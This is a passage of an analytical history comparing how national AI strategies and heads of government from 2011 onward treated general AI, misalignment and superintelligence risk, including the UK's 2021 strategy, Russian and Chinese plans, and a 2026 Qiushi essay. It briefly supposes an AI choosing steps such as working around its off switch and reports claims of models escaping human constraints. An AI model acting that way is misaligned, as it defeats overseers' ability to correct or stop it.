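The ministers for science and for digital industries raised no such objection in their covering letter to the Government's reply. They called the Lords' work timely, well-informed and "responsibly sensitive to the multidimensional implications" of AI (Gyimah and James, 2018). A polite letter is weak evidence of policy, but an observer in June 2018 would have had little reason to expect that a British government would soon single out general AI as a risk.

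### The sentence of September 2021

The *National AI Strategy* appeared three years later, on 22 September 2021. The digital secretary presented it to Parliament as a command paper, the form governments use for major policy statements. Its main theme is growth, and in their introduction the business and digital secretaries promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world".

The passage on general AI comes near the end, under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". The UK Government wrote there that it took seriously both the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI and "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world".

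With the adjective "non-aligned", British ministers located the danger in the machine's goals. The American law of 2003 and the European Parliament's recital of 2017 had both focused on AI surpassing people in ability. The British wording presumes that someone could build a general AI whose goals differ from what people intend. It also implies that an aligned one is possible, because otherwise the adjective would be unnecessary. None of this requires the AI to be conscious or malicious, so the "Terminator" question does not arise.

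The National AI Strategy did not specify whose intentions an AI must follow to count as aligned. A general AI that carried out a dictator's plans would be aligned with the dictator. Beckstead and Ord had raised a similar danger in the 2014 evidence volume. The strategy covered hostile states and other "bad actors" separately.

Ministers accepted the risk, but they also avoided describing the harm. "Unforeseeable changes" might include human extinction, mass unemployment or a cure for cancer, and the phrase is consistent with Good's uncertainty about whether the effect would be beneficial or harmful. The word "catastrophic" appears only in the list of actions, where ministers did not expressly connect it with general AI.

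### Why the next sentence is about deepfakes

The ministers immediately turned to risks that "must be considered here and now", such as deepfakes, targeted misinformation and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. This resembles the Lords' preference for mundane risks, but the ministers' sentence begins "There are also risks", so it adds the present dangers to the long-term one rather than replacing it.

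The turn has several plausible explanations. The strategy covered ten years, and a department can more easily justify spending on frauds already happening than on a machine that does not exist. The government had also just promised an AI boom and may have wanted to avoid sounding alarmed.

The rest of the paragraph gives another reason: AI was expected to become "more general" by degrees and spread into more parts of life, which would require a broad view of its effects. It calls for protection from people who misuse AI and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". On this account, general AI may have no clear arrival date, and the same officials would have to deal, at different times, with a program that forges a politician's voice and a system that pursues the wrong goal.

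In the 2016 White House report, the American committee had cited a similar link between present and future risks as a reason not to change policy. The British ministers started from nearly the same idea but gave officials specific work on the long-term risk.

### The tasks

The tasks are in the risk section, the numbered actions at the end of the chapter, and a summary of key actions near the front.

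| Task | Who would do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate processes across government to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks" (action 9) | Office for AI | None given with the action |
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | Not named | Six months |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | "The government" | None |
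| Consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue" | Central government and the national security bodies | None |
| Understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks" (action 10) | Government, with national security, defence and leading researchers | "Next 12 months and beyond" |

Action 9 was the most concrete of these because it named an office and two activities. The Office for AI would look at how much technical expertise the government had and at the value of research infrastructure. Both are sensible places to start, because officials who cannot tell a real advance from a publicity stunt will not assess long-term risk accurately, and outside researchers without powerful computers may be unable to test the systems that matter.

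In 2014, Beckstead and Ord asked the government to include long-term AI risks in its horizon scanning. Walport and Craig took up horizon scanning but did not mention AI. The request to include AI took almost seven years to become government policy.

The security task was potentially the strongest, because matters at the top of the security agenda reach senior ministers and can draw on secret intelligence. But the task was only to "consider" the issue, and the ministers did not describe what would change afterwards. The same paragraph mentions powers under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block or impose conditions on certain investments and takeovers. They intended to use these powers against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". This might stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI company, but it would not stop a friendly company from building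 a non-aligned system by mistake.

Action 10 was a commitment to *understand how to* prevent catastrophes, which is more modest than it sounds. The summary of key actions words it more weakly, as understanding what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Mitigation is weaker than prevention because it can include limiting the damage after a disaster, which would be little help if the disaster killed everyone. The summary also added advancing AI to what had been purely a safety task.

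Other actions in the same list were easier to check because they would produce public documents. Ministers promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022, a roadmap for AI assurance (ways of verifying that a system is trustworthy), and a standard for transparency about the algorithms that public bodies use. The long-term assessment did not have to be published, so officials could have completed or abandoned it without the public knowing.

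### Delivery, 2022–2023

The UK Government had promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage by the end of 2021, along with regular indicators of progress. The action plan appeared in July 2022, more than six months late. When the horizon-scanning work fell due in March 2022, Parliament therefore had no published plan to check it against.

The white paper on regulation was delayed further. In an interim policy paper in July 2022, ministers asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks. This was reasonable advice for medicines or aviation regulators, who should not hold up a useful product over an imagined fault. But general AI was still hypothetical in 2022, so a regulator who followed the advice would have left it alone, and no regulator had it as a main responsibility anyway. The policy paper did not cancel the tasks of 2021, but as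 a result of it, only the central offices were likely to do them.

The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, came out in March 2023, about a year late. Ministers proposed that central government identify and assess risks that cut across the work of separate regulators. They gave existential risk from general AI as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk.

The white paper was plainer than the 2021 strategy in one respect, because it used the word "existential" where the strategy had referred to unforeseeable changes. It also called the risk "low", a judgement the strategy had avoided. The Office for AI had been given the job in 2021 of helping government make such estimates accurately. The white paper accepted that officials should examine the risk but made it less central to policy, and it proposed no new legal duties for companies trying to build general AI.

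### How much the sentence committed ministers to

One reason to read the 2021 sentence as a real commitment is that it had the authority of the whole government, not just a committee or an adviser. Ministers could have left the subject out of the "real" risks, as the Lords did, or used a definition that excluded it, as the German government did. Instead, they named the risk in technical language that suggests some familiarity with the research, and they made the Office for AI responsible for assessing it. Two related tasks also appeared in the summary of key actions, the part busy officials are most likely to read.

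The Government still held this position in December 2025, when a member of the Lords asked how it assessed the risks of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for ministers that there was considerable debate and uncertainty, but that the possibility of general AI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". She said the AI Security Institute's role was to build an evidence base, which is much the same job as the long-term assessment of 2021. This is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems, because the institute dates from 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the politics of the subject, and a government might have created it even if nobody had written the earlier sentence.

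The case for reading it as a signal rests mainly on what ministers left out. The risk section contains no budget, no definition of "non-aligned" and no description of what officials should do if an assessment found cause for concern. Most of its verbs are about learning: assess, monitor, consider, understand. The plan that was supposed to make the work measurable was late, and in the next policy paper the government steered regulators away from hypothetical risks. The section was also an easy way to reassure researchers who cared about the subject when Britain was competing for AI researchers.

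Learning was nevertheless a fair first task in 2021, when few officials anywhere knew much about alignment, and a government that skipped it might have written bad rules. The delays do not prove bad faith, since the ordinary white paper on regulation was later than the action plan. Ministers seem to have made a genuine but small commitment to find out more. They did not promise to restrict, inspect or slow down anything, and the strategy placed no new obligation on companies developing general AI in Britain.

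## National AI strategies compared, 2017–2022

In 2018, the German cabinet defined general AI but left it out of its strategy. In October 2019, President Vladimir Putin made creating general AI an aim of Russian science. In 2021, British ministers said they took the risk of non-aligned general AI seriously. Because governments mentioned general AI for such different reasons, the number that did so is a poor guide to how many were worried about it.

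### Russia's research goal

Putin approved a national AI strategy up to 2030 in the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy uses "artificial general intelligence" and "strong artificial intelligence" as synonyms for a system that can, like a person, solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. It classes the machine-learning systems of 2019 as weak AI.

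This definition is looser than the usual one, because "various problems" need not include every cognitive task. It also requires the machine to think, which is hard to test. Officials might therefore have had trouble telling whether Russian scientists had reached the goal.

Under the strategy, basic research has to aim at fundamentally new results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence". The drafters named three priorities:

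- *Imitating biological decision-making*, such as that of a bee swarm or an ant hill. No single ant has a plan of the nest, yet the colony builds one.
- *Learning without help and adapting to new objectives*. A program that plans lorry routes might learn to schedule hospital beds without engineers rebuilding it.
- *Breaking down difficult tasks*. If someone asked such a system to organise a conference, it would work out for itself that it had to book a hall and invite speakers.

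These abilities would make a system more useful but harder to supervise. A program that chooses its own intermediate steps can choose one that nobody wanted, such as working around its off switch. The Russian strategy, unlike the American research plan of 2016, did not call for research on controlling systems with these abilities.

Russia's 2019 National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence said that creating strong AI might lead to positive changes but also to "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that accompany AI's development. This attributes the harm to changes in society and technology, not to the AI's own goals. Mass unemployment easily fits this description, but loss of control fits only if "technological changes" is read very broadly. The British wording of 2021 was equally vague about the harm but more specific about the kind of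 AI that might cause it.

The Russian text acknowledges that strong AI could do harm, but it defers the risk and treats creating strong AI as a goal. Its safeguards concern AI in general. One principle forbids using AI to harm people or organisations intentionally and calls for preventing other "negative consequences" of its use. The text also proposes that the law let AI systems make some decisions alone, except where a decision might infringe people's rights or where a state function protects public or national safety. These exceptions sensibly limit where officials may use AI, but they would not restrain a system that escaped from a laboratory.

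The Russian strategy comes closest to setting a task when it requires research that forecasts the development of AI and its social and ethical aspects. Officials must take the results into account when they make decisions. This goes further than the 2016 White House report, which attached no consequences to its milestones. But the Russian strategy does not assign the forecasts to an office, set a date for them or mention general AI in connection with them.

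The goal had much firmer support than the forecasts. Putin ordered the government to fund the decree in the federal budgets from 2020 to 2030 and to report to him every year. The main measures of research success for 2024 were articles and their citations, registered inventions and similar results, and technologies in practical use. None of these measured whether anyone could control what the researchers had built. The decree also warned that excessive regulation might slow AI down, and it called for informing the public about "the benefits and the safety" of using AI.

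Putin amended the strategy on 15 February 2024. The Russian state news agency TASS counted about 40 pages of changes and quoted a passage that blamed new challenges partly on restrictions by "unfriendly countries". The amendments added definitions of strong AI and large generative models, according to *Russia*, a notice from the legal information service DataGuidance. Strong AI thus remained in Russian policy after large generative models became familiar to the public.

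### What China wanted to control

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017, eight days before Japan's draft guidelines on controllability came out. The plan called for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The Chinese and Japanese texts use nearly the same word for controllability, but they apply it to different things.

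The Japanese guidelines concern whether a developer or operator can stop a particular system. The Chinese phrase refers to controlling the *development* of AI, and the surrounding text is about government. Just before it, the State Council listed changes in employment, effects on law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and challenges to international norms as problems that AI might cause. A ministry could license and inspect every AI company in the country without ensuring that every system could be switched off, and a foreign company's delivery robot could have a reliable off switch but still be outside the ministry's control.

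Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security", and the published English version of the State Council's plan used "security" throughout the safety section. *China's plan to lead in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a contributor's retranslation of the section for this reason. In English, an "AI security" warning system sounds like a defence against hackers or spies, while an "AI safety" warning system could also watch for dangerous behaviour by the AI itself. The State Council's instructions cover some of each, calling for research on AI's effects on national security and the protection of secrets, and for tests of how complex, risky, uncertain and interpretable AI systems are.

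China's State Council ordered an early-warning mechanism, a platform for testing AI in different fields, and continued forecasting of the technology. It expected China to be able to assess and control AI's safety by 2025. An office in the Ministry of Science and Technology would carry out the plan, and an advisory committee would study forward-looking strategic questions. Many of these measures could also have been used to address risks from superintelligence. But the State Council's stated priorities were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and it did not explicitly name loss of control as a long-term concern.

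The plan does mention intelligence beyond the human level, but as an ambition and without any warning. The State Council wanted "hybrid" systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". A person remains part of the process in these systems, as when a driver and a computer steer a car together, so this was not a plan for a superintelligence working alone. It is close to the "augmented intelligence" that de Ganay and Gillot had recommended to the French parliament four months earlier.

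It is harder to say whether the plan made general AI a research goal. The Chinese original lists mathematical models of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), now the usual Chinese term for general AI, among basic theories. The English translation calls them "common AI data models", which is a possible reading because *tongyong* also means "common" or "general-purpose", and elsewhere the plan uses the word for ordinary computer chips and software. The English phrase "general AI models" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean models of general AI or AI models for general use. The item appears without explanation in a list about big data, so it is weak evidence that the State Council was aiming for a machine with all of a person's abilities.

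### "Robot alienation"

The State Council also promised, in its section on law and ethics, that China would study "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision" and work with other countries on them. "Robot alienation" may refer to AI with the wrong goals.

The translator on LessWrong explained that the first character in the word for "alienation" (异化) means "different" or "abnormal", the second means "transform", and Chinese writers typically use the word for Karl Marx's theory of alienation. A search for it alongside the word for "robot" found few results apart from the plan itself. The translator guessed that the drafters meant robots developing alien or unaligned values. Another suggestion in the discussion was that they meant the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots.

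If "robot alienation" refers to misaligned machines, the Chinese government committed itself to studying them four years before the British strategy, in a document of equal or greater authority. There is some support for this reading, because the State Council dealt with employment separately and at length and paired robot alienation with safety supervision, which suggests a problem with the robots. But Marx's theory of alienation is about workers, and any Chinese official would have known it. The State Council did not explain the two-character term for alienation, so its meaning remains uncertain and the phrase should not count as a firm early acceptance of the risk.

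Chinese experts were discussing AI safety at about this time. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* describes a new book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent, with chapters calling for more awareness of safety. It also reports that there was no consensus in China on where AI development would end. The State Council's plan was mainly about growth, with a target for the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan a year by 2020, which the Future of Humanity Institute calculated as a tenfold increase in three years.

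### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on the challenges of governing AI. The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also states explicitly that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect during an "intelligence explosion", and that this might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage eleven days later.

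Here one sentence mentions an intelligence explosion, misaligned goals and human survival. The 2017 plan at most hints at misalignment, in an unexplained phrase, and does not mention survival. The translation is slightly uncertain, because some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, but the rest of the sentence leaves little doubt about the danger.

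The 2017 plan has more authority than the *Qiushi* essay because the State Council adopted it and gave ministries work to do. *Qiushi* is very authoritative for a journal, and jacquesthibs reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. In the essay, Qing Yuan asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control at all times, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Because countries distrust one another, Qing Yuan recommended that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

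In September 2026, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers were warning about.

### Seven countries side by side

The table lists one leading text, or two closely related ones, for each country. The French text is a parliamentary report and the Japanese one is a set of voluntary guidelines, so neither has the authority of a national strategy.

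| Country and date | Term | Use | Framing of the risk | Task attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 and 2019 | "Long-term AI safety and value-alignment" | Danger | Deferred in the 2016 White House report, accepted as a research topic in both research plans | Four kinds of research, with no agency or budget |
| France, March 2017 | *IA forte* (strong AI) | Danger | Dismissed for the near future, deferred for the long term | None on strong AI |
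| China, July 2017 | "Robot alienation" | Unclear | Accepted only if the phrase means misaligned machines | International study |
| Japan, July 2017 | "Controllability" | Danger, mostly from ordinary systems | No verdict on superintelligence; control accepted as an engineering aim | Developers should pay attention to it |
| Germany, November 2018 | "Strong" AI | Definition set aside | None | None |
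| Russia, October 2019 | "Artificial general intelligence (strong artificial intelligence)" | Research goal | Deferred, with the harm unspecified | Forecasts of AI in general |
| United Kingdom, September 2021 | "Non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" | Danger | Accepted | The Office for AI coordinates assessment of long-term risks |

Of these seven governments, Russia's most clearly wanted to create general AI, but it asked for no research on how to control it. Britain's expressed the clearest concern but did not plan to build such a system. This is unfortunate because the people who set out to build a machine are in the best position to make it safe. It may have mattered little, since a government can announce a research goal without having the scientists, computers or money to reach it.

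### What cross-national studies counted

Researchers have compared national strategies many times, usually to find out what governments want from AI and what role they see for themselves. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, analysed 213 documents from 54 countries by computer. *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* examined 31 strategies by reading and coding them and by topic modelling, in which software identifies groups of words that tend to appear together.

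Topic modelling can identify a strategy's main themes, but it is bad at finding a single sentence. The British Government's acceptance of the risk from general AI in 2021 rests on one sentence of roughly 30 words. In a strategy of 20,000 words, a sentence of that length would make up 0.15% of the text, and most of its words, such as "general", "intelligence" and "risk", would also appear in passages on other subjects, so the software would almost certainly miss it.

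Broad categories can hide the same information. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Desouza, 2023) describes a study that rated strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and the development of skills and capacity. The study found that some countries prioritised AI's promise and others prioritised reducing its risks, but a government could belong to the second group because it worried about medical records. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) has a category for analysing emerging challenges from AI, which might include inquiries into both deepfakes and loss of control.

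*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) is the study that addresses general AI most directly. It examined official documents from eleven countries (Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union and other international bodies. It concluded that the term AGI did not appear in any of the official AI laws it examined, and its abstract states that none of the countries' official AI documents addressed the issue.

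That conclusion is wrong for at least Russia and Britain. Putin's 2019 decree, which Koundouri and colleagues themselves name as the source of Russia's strategy, makes general AI a research goal. Britain's 2021 strategy also mentions general AI, although their account of Britain relies mainly on documents from 2025.

Their word counts do not test the claim either, because they measure how much a document is about risk, not which risks its drafters had in mind. They cover ten keywords, each counted as a share of the document: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic. AGI was not on the list, and Russia is missing from the table of results. "Risk" made up 0.885% of the Australian text, compared with 0.742% of the British and 0.046% of the Chinese.

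The Chinese figures also suggest that the sample did not include the 2017 plan. Every keyword that appears in the Chinese text has a share of 0.046%, 0.093% or 0.139%. These look like one, two and three occurrences in a document of about 2,160 words, and the plan is many times longer than that. The figures probably come from a short, more recent regulation, which is poor evidence of what the government wrote in 2017.

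The finding therefore needs checking for the other countries too. Koundouri and colleagues cite a 2025–2027 public-service strategy for Canada and 2024 safety guidelines for Australia, neither of which shows what officials there had written before 2022. For India they do cite the 2018 national strategy, but after the mistake about Russia, their statement alone does not establish that it omits general AI.

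They also counted 1,015 academic papers on general AI and 1,639 on AI law. The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom published the most on both subjects. Official texts from these four countries also discuss, or may discuss, general AI. Officials may be more likely to write about an idea if scientists in their own country study it. But countries with large research systems publish more about nearly everything, and Japan, whose officials wrote about controllability in unusual detail, was in the lowest group for papers on AI law.

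A more reliable count would have to start with the strategies in their original languages. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* lists some countries whose strategies are in Azerbaijani, Bulgarian, Czech, French, German, Greek or Spanish. Someone would then need to read each passage and record whether it described a goal, a definition or a danger.

### How to read silence

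When a strategy doesn't mention general AI, its drafters may have decided the danger wasn't real, or they may never have discussed it. Suppose, for example, that the drafters of 10 strategies out of 40 considered the danger and rejected it, but only two of those 10 strategies gave reasons, while the drafters of the other 30 never thought about it. Of the 38 strategies that don't mention the danger, only 8 (21%) would reflect a judgement, so it would be a mistake to treat all 38 as evidence of official scepticism.

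To explain the absence they reported, Koundouri and colleagues suggested that lawmakers might believe existing laws are adequate, or that special laws will be necessary only once general AI exists. Both explanations assume that lawmakers had thought about the matter, but for many strategies the simpler explanation is that the drafters were focused on other subjects.

Most strategies were economic plans. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) identified twelve objectives in the strategies it compared, and found that economic competitiveness and scientific leadership were central. A ministry that wants to attract AI companies may leave out a remote danger because mentioning it could deter them. The omission is therefore evidence of the document's purpose more than of the ministry's beliefs about the danger.

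*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined African AI strategies, some of them later than 2022, and found that every country it studied presented AI as a means of development. Nigeria connected AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety was uneven and mostly concerned near-term risks. A government with no company close to building general AI could reasonably decide that it had little influence over the danger of an existential catastrophe. The danger could still be real, since such a catastrophe would not stop at the borders of the country that caused it.

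Omitting catastrophic AI risk is stronger evidence of a government body's priorities when its drafters had an obvious place to mention it. In 2017, China's State Council named social ethics as a long-term concern but made no clear reference to loss of control in that passage, which is some evidence of its priorities at the time. The European Parliament's omission is stronger evidence because members removed a sentence about human survival from the draft, although their reasons are unclear.

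A subject may also be missing from one document because officials covered it in another. Japan's 2019 social principles omit controllability, but its 2017 guidelines include a separate principle on it.

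## Heads of government on superintelligence before 2023

Six leaders made remarks related to superintelligence between 2011 and 2019, but only President Barack Obama discussed superintelligent machines directly. There may well be others, because leaders speak in public almost every day and many of their remarks have no English translation. A president or prime minister can raise a subject without going through the several offices that handle a strategy before it is published, and can reach far more people. But officials do not have to act on such a remark unless someone turns it into policy.

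Talk of machines taking over can refer to at least four dangers: a machine might escape everyone's control, somebody might use it to harm or spy on people, a rival country might build it first, or machines might take people's jobs. These dangers need different remedies. For example, retraining helps a lorry driver who has lost work to a machine, but it does not help control a machine that resists being switched off.

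### A joke in Pittsburgh and a Go match

Obama touched on the subject five years before his best-known remarks about it. On 24 June 2011, he told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that one of his duties as commander in chief was "to keep an eye on robots", and that the ones built there seemed peaceful, "at least for now" (Obama, 2011). The official record marks laughter twice, and the joke works only if the audience knows the idea of a robot uprising and doesn't expect one.

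President Obama joked about keeping watch on robots on the day he launched a manufacturing programme that promised funding for more of them through a new National Robotics Initiative. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute wrote that his tongue was firmly in his cheek, but that robots were a serious part of the plan. *CMU Applauds National Robotics Initiative* (Thomas, 2011) described the initiative's purpose as robots that work beside people and improve their "capabilities, performance and safety".

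China's premier, Li Keqiang, came a little closer to the subject on 16 March 2016, just after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. At a press conference, he brought up the match as "a lighthearted topic" while discussing relations with Japan and South Korea. According to the bilingual text in China Daily (2016), he declined to comment on the result but said that the machine, after all, "is designed and made by humans". The interpreter added "designed"; in Chinese, Li said only that the machine was man-made.

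The extra word makes the reassurance sound stronger than it was. Engineers designed how AlphaGo learned, but they did not choose its moves. Li did not say what he was reassuring people about, and he went straight on to smart manufacturing and high-quality products. The South China Morning Post's live report, *We’ll stabilise China’s economy*, shows the same change of subject, from a human creation to a "big world market" that the three countries could explore together. He was talking about trade and gave no opinion on whether machines might one day surpass people in general.

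### Obama and the benchmarks

Obama's fullest statement appeared in *Wired* magazine on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House report. He was guest-editing the November issue and had chosen Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to join him at the White House for a conversation about AI. MIRI published extracts and noted that Obama had answered questions about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

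He thought general AI was "a reasonably long way away" and said he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he had spoken to people such as Elon Musk who were concerned about "the superintelligent machine", and he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, "our kids, or our grandkids" could "figure it out". He added that it might never come, since some people argued that the problem was harder than it looked.

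Obama probably meant loss of control, because the questions were about Bostrom's book and he treated security threats separately. He didn't describe what such a machine might do. He deferred the issue, but more carefully than most, since he gave officials something to watch.

The weak point in Obama's remark is the idea that the problem would fall to the grandchildren. A civil servant who was 35 when he spoke would be 59 in 2040, the date from the survey in the White House report, and quite possibly still at work. If the survey was roughly right, the people who had to figure it out already worked in government.

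### Putin and the ruler of the world

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin said in an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. He also said that AI brings "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict", according to a translation by the state-funded broadcaster RT quoted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017).

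The exact wording of Putin's famous remark is not entirely certain. The Kremlin transcript reposted as *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (Putin, 2017) contains only his opening remarks, which do not mention AI, so the quotation depends on news reports, whose translations differ slightly. In Gant News, the threats are difficult "to foresee today", and in the Associated Press report in Fox News' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), they are "difficult to predict now". Both suggest that the threats might become clearer later, but the RT version does not.

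Putin's other remarks that day point to national rivalry. He told pupils in his opening remarks that competition was "always strong and even fierce" and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender", in the translation carried by SBS's *Putin* (2017).

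Putin's famous sentence about the leader in AI becoming ruler of the world depends on AI obeying its owner. If nobody could control the most advanced systems, building them first would not give anyone that power. Putin was describing the danger that Beckstead and Ord had put at the start of their 2014 chapter, that one country could gain a decisive advantage. The unspecified "threats" he mentioned could include loss of control, but nothing else in the reports suggests that he had it in mind.

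He also said that a monopoly would be undesirable and that if Russia led in AI, it would share the technology as it shared its nuclear technology. Levine (2017), in *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, observed that these more reassuring words were "lost in the din". They may not have reassured everyone who heard them, because Russia sells nuclear power stations to other countries but does not sell them nuclear weapons.

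### Two French presidents

A signed editorial by President François Hollande, dated 21 March 2017, opens *La stratégie IA en France* (2017), the French government's press pack for the launch of a national AI plan. Hollande wrote that AI stirred up hopes of a humanity freed from exhausting work, fears of killer robots, and "le fantasme d'un au-delà de l'Homme" ("the fantasy of something beyond Man"). He attributed the deepest anxieties to possible "mésusages" ("misuses").

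He continued that imagination would soon meet reality, probably faster than people had believed a short time before. His examples were driverless cars, predictive medicine, decision aids at work, security systems and companion robots, and he gave no warning about strong AI. He neither accepted nor rejected the idea of machines that surpass people, although the word "fantasme" discourages readers from taking it seriously.

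Emmanuel Macron presented France's national AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* quotes him as saying the AI revolution "won't happen in 50 or 60 years, it's happening right now". *Wired* published an interview with him the same week.

In Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018), Macron said that AI could "totally dismantle our national cohesion". His example was medical records, which could transform health care or be abused by private companies. He also spoke of biased algorithms, the possibility that change would destroy jobs "in the very short run", and American technology companies that might become "too big to be governed". None of the answers Axios selected was about AI more intelligent than humans.

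Two of Macron's remarks concern human control over ordinary machines. He was "dead against" letting AI kill, because somebody must always be responsible. That was a decision about what governments should allow, and it can stand however much the machines improve. He also called it "pure imagination" that cars would operate without drivers, since people would still have to make the critical choices. This was a forecast about what machines would be able to do, and companies have since put cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. A government that relied on his forecast would have had no rules ready for them.

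### Johnson's terminators

On 24 September 2019, Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean robots that look after old people or "pink eyed terminators" that arrive from the future to "cull the human race" (Johnson, 2019, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*).

On its own, the question is about extinction, but the speech around it is mostly about surveillance. Johnson began by saying that the human race had controlled its earlier inventions, from print to atomic power, and that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". He feared that people were losing control of their data. He imagined a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that "will pretend to take orders" while it watches its owner. A machine that only pretends to obey is close to what alignment researchers worry about, but Johnson was describing a surveillance device. When he asked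 whether machines had been "insidiously programmed to fool us", he was assuming a programmer who wanted to fool people. The danger he described at greatest length was misuse, above all by governments that censor and monitor their citizens.

Besides terminators, Johnson said that synthetic biology might bring "terrifying limbless chickens" to people's tables and that nanotechnology might leave tiny robots multiplying inside human cells. He compared such fears with the belief in 1829 that the human body could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's Rocket, an early locomotive, and with opposition to vaccines. "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism," he said. The passage comes closer to dismissing a machine catastrophe than to deferring it, though Johnson never called one impossible.

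### Why a joke commits nobody

Obama's line about peaceful robots and Johnson's question about terminators both suggested a machine uprising without claiming that one could happen. Johnson's question could not be false, and anyone who challenged Obama's joke would have seemed to miss the point. *The Terminator* also supplied the details, so neither speaker had to explain how the danger would arise, how likely it was or who should prevent it.

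One way to judge how far a leader committed himself is to remove the imagery and see what claim remains. The joke in Pittsburgh makes no claim without the robots, and Johnson's question without the terminators amounts only to the observation that AI might do good or harm. Obama's 2016 answer still makes a claim because he named a kind of machine, a rough period and a task, and a journalist could have asked him a year later what the benchmarks were.

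Jokes let a politician mention a strange subject early, at little risk, to people who would never read a technical paper. But the audience may remember only the joke. Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), an agency report, describes "laughs and baffled looks" from delegates, and its headline omits Johnson's proposal for a common set of global principles for new technology.

### Speech beside policy

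The last column of the table gives the nearest text or programme from the same leader's government, whether or not it dealt with superintelligence.

| Remark | Danger mainly meant | Framing of superintelligence | Nearest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, June 2011 | None (a joke) | None | National Robotics Initiative, same day |
| Li, March 2016 | None named | None | National AI plan, July 2017 |
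| Obama, October 2016 | Loss of control | Deferred | White House report, same day |
| Hollande, March 2017 | Misuse | None | National plan, same day |
| Putin, September 2017 | National rivalry | None | National strategy, October 2019 |
| Macron, March 2018 | Misuse, bias and job loss | None | National strategy, same week |
| Johnson, September 2019 | Misuse, mainly surveillance | Close to dismissed | National AI Strategy, September 2021 |

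Obama's interview comes closest to his government's policy, as set out in the White House report published the same day. The report went slightly further than he did by recommending that research on longer-term capabilities start immediately, while Obama was content to let a later generation work out the answer.

Like France's presidents, its policies did not address the distant future. In 2017 the French government planned to bid for a European research project worth €1 billion, help ten start-ups raise more than €25 million each within five years, and study AI's effects on employment. It also ran a public vote on "UtopIA" projects, which were meant to be a positive symbol of AI, as the Eiffel Tower had been of the nineteenth century. This responded to the fears Hollande had listed by trying to improve how the public felt about machines rather than by changing the machines themselves.

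Macron's strategy came with €1.5 billion, according to Campus France's *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron sur l'intelligence artificielle au sommet AI For Humanity* (2018). BloombergQuint's *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (2018) noted that it drew on Cédric Villani's proposals. EPIC's *French President* (2018) reported Macron's promise that algorithms used by the government, or by companies with public funding, would be open to inspection. This promise matched his worry about bias and meant that a citizen refused a benefit could find out why.

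Li and Putin spoke before their governments had published national AI strategies. China's 2017 plan, like Li's remarks, emphasized industry and expressed no alarm. Russia's 2019 strategy turned Putin's talk of leadership into a funded research goal and described the dangers about as vaguely as he had. Neither remark can be shown to have caused the policy that followed.

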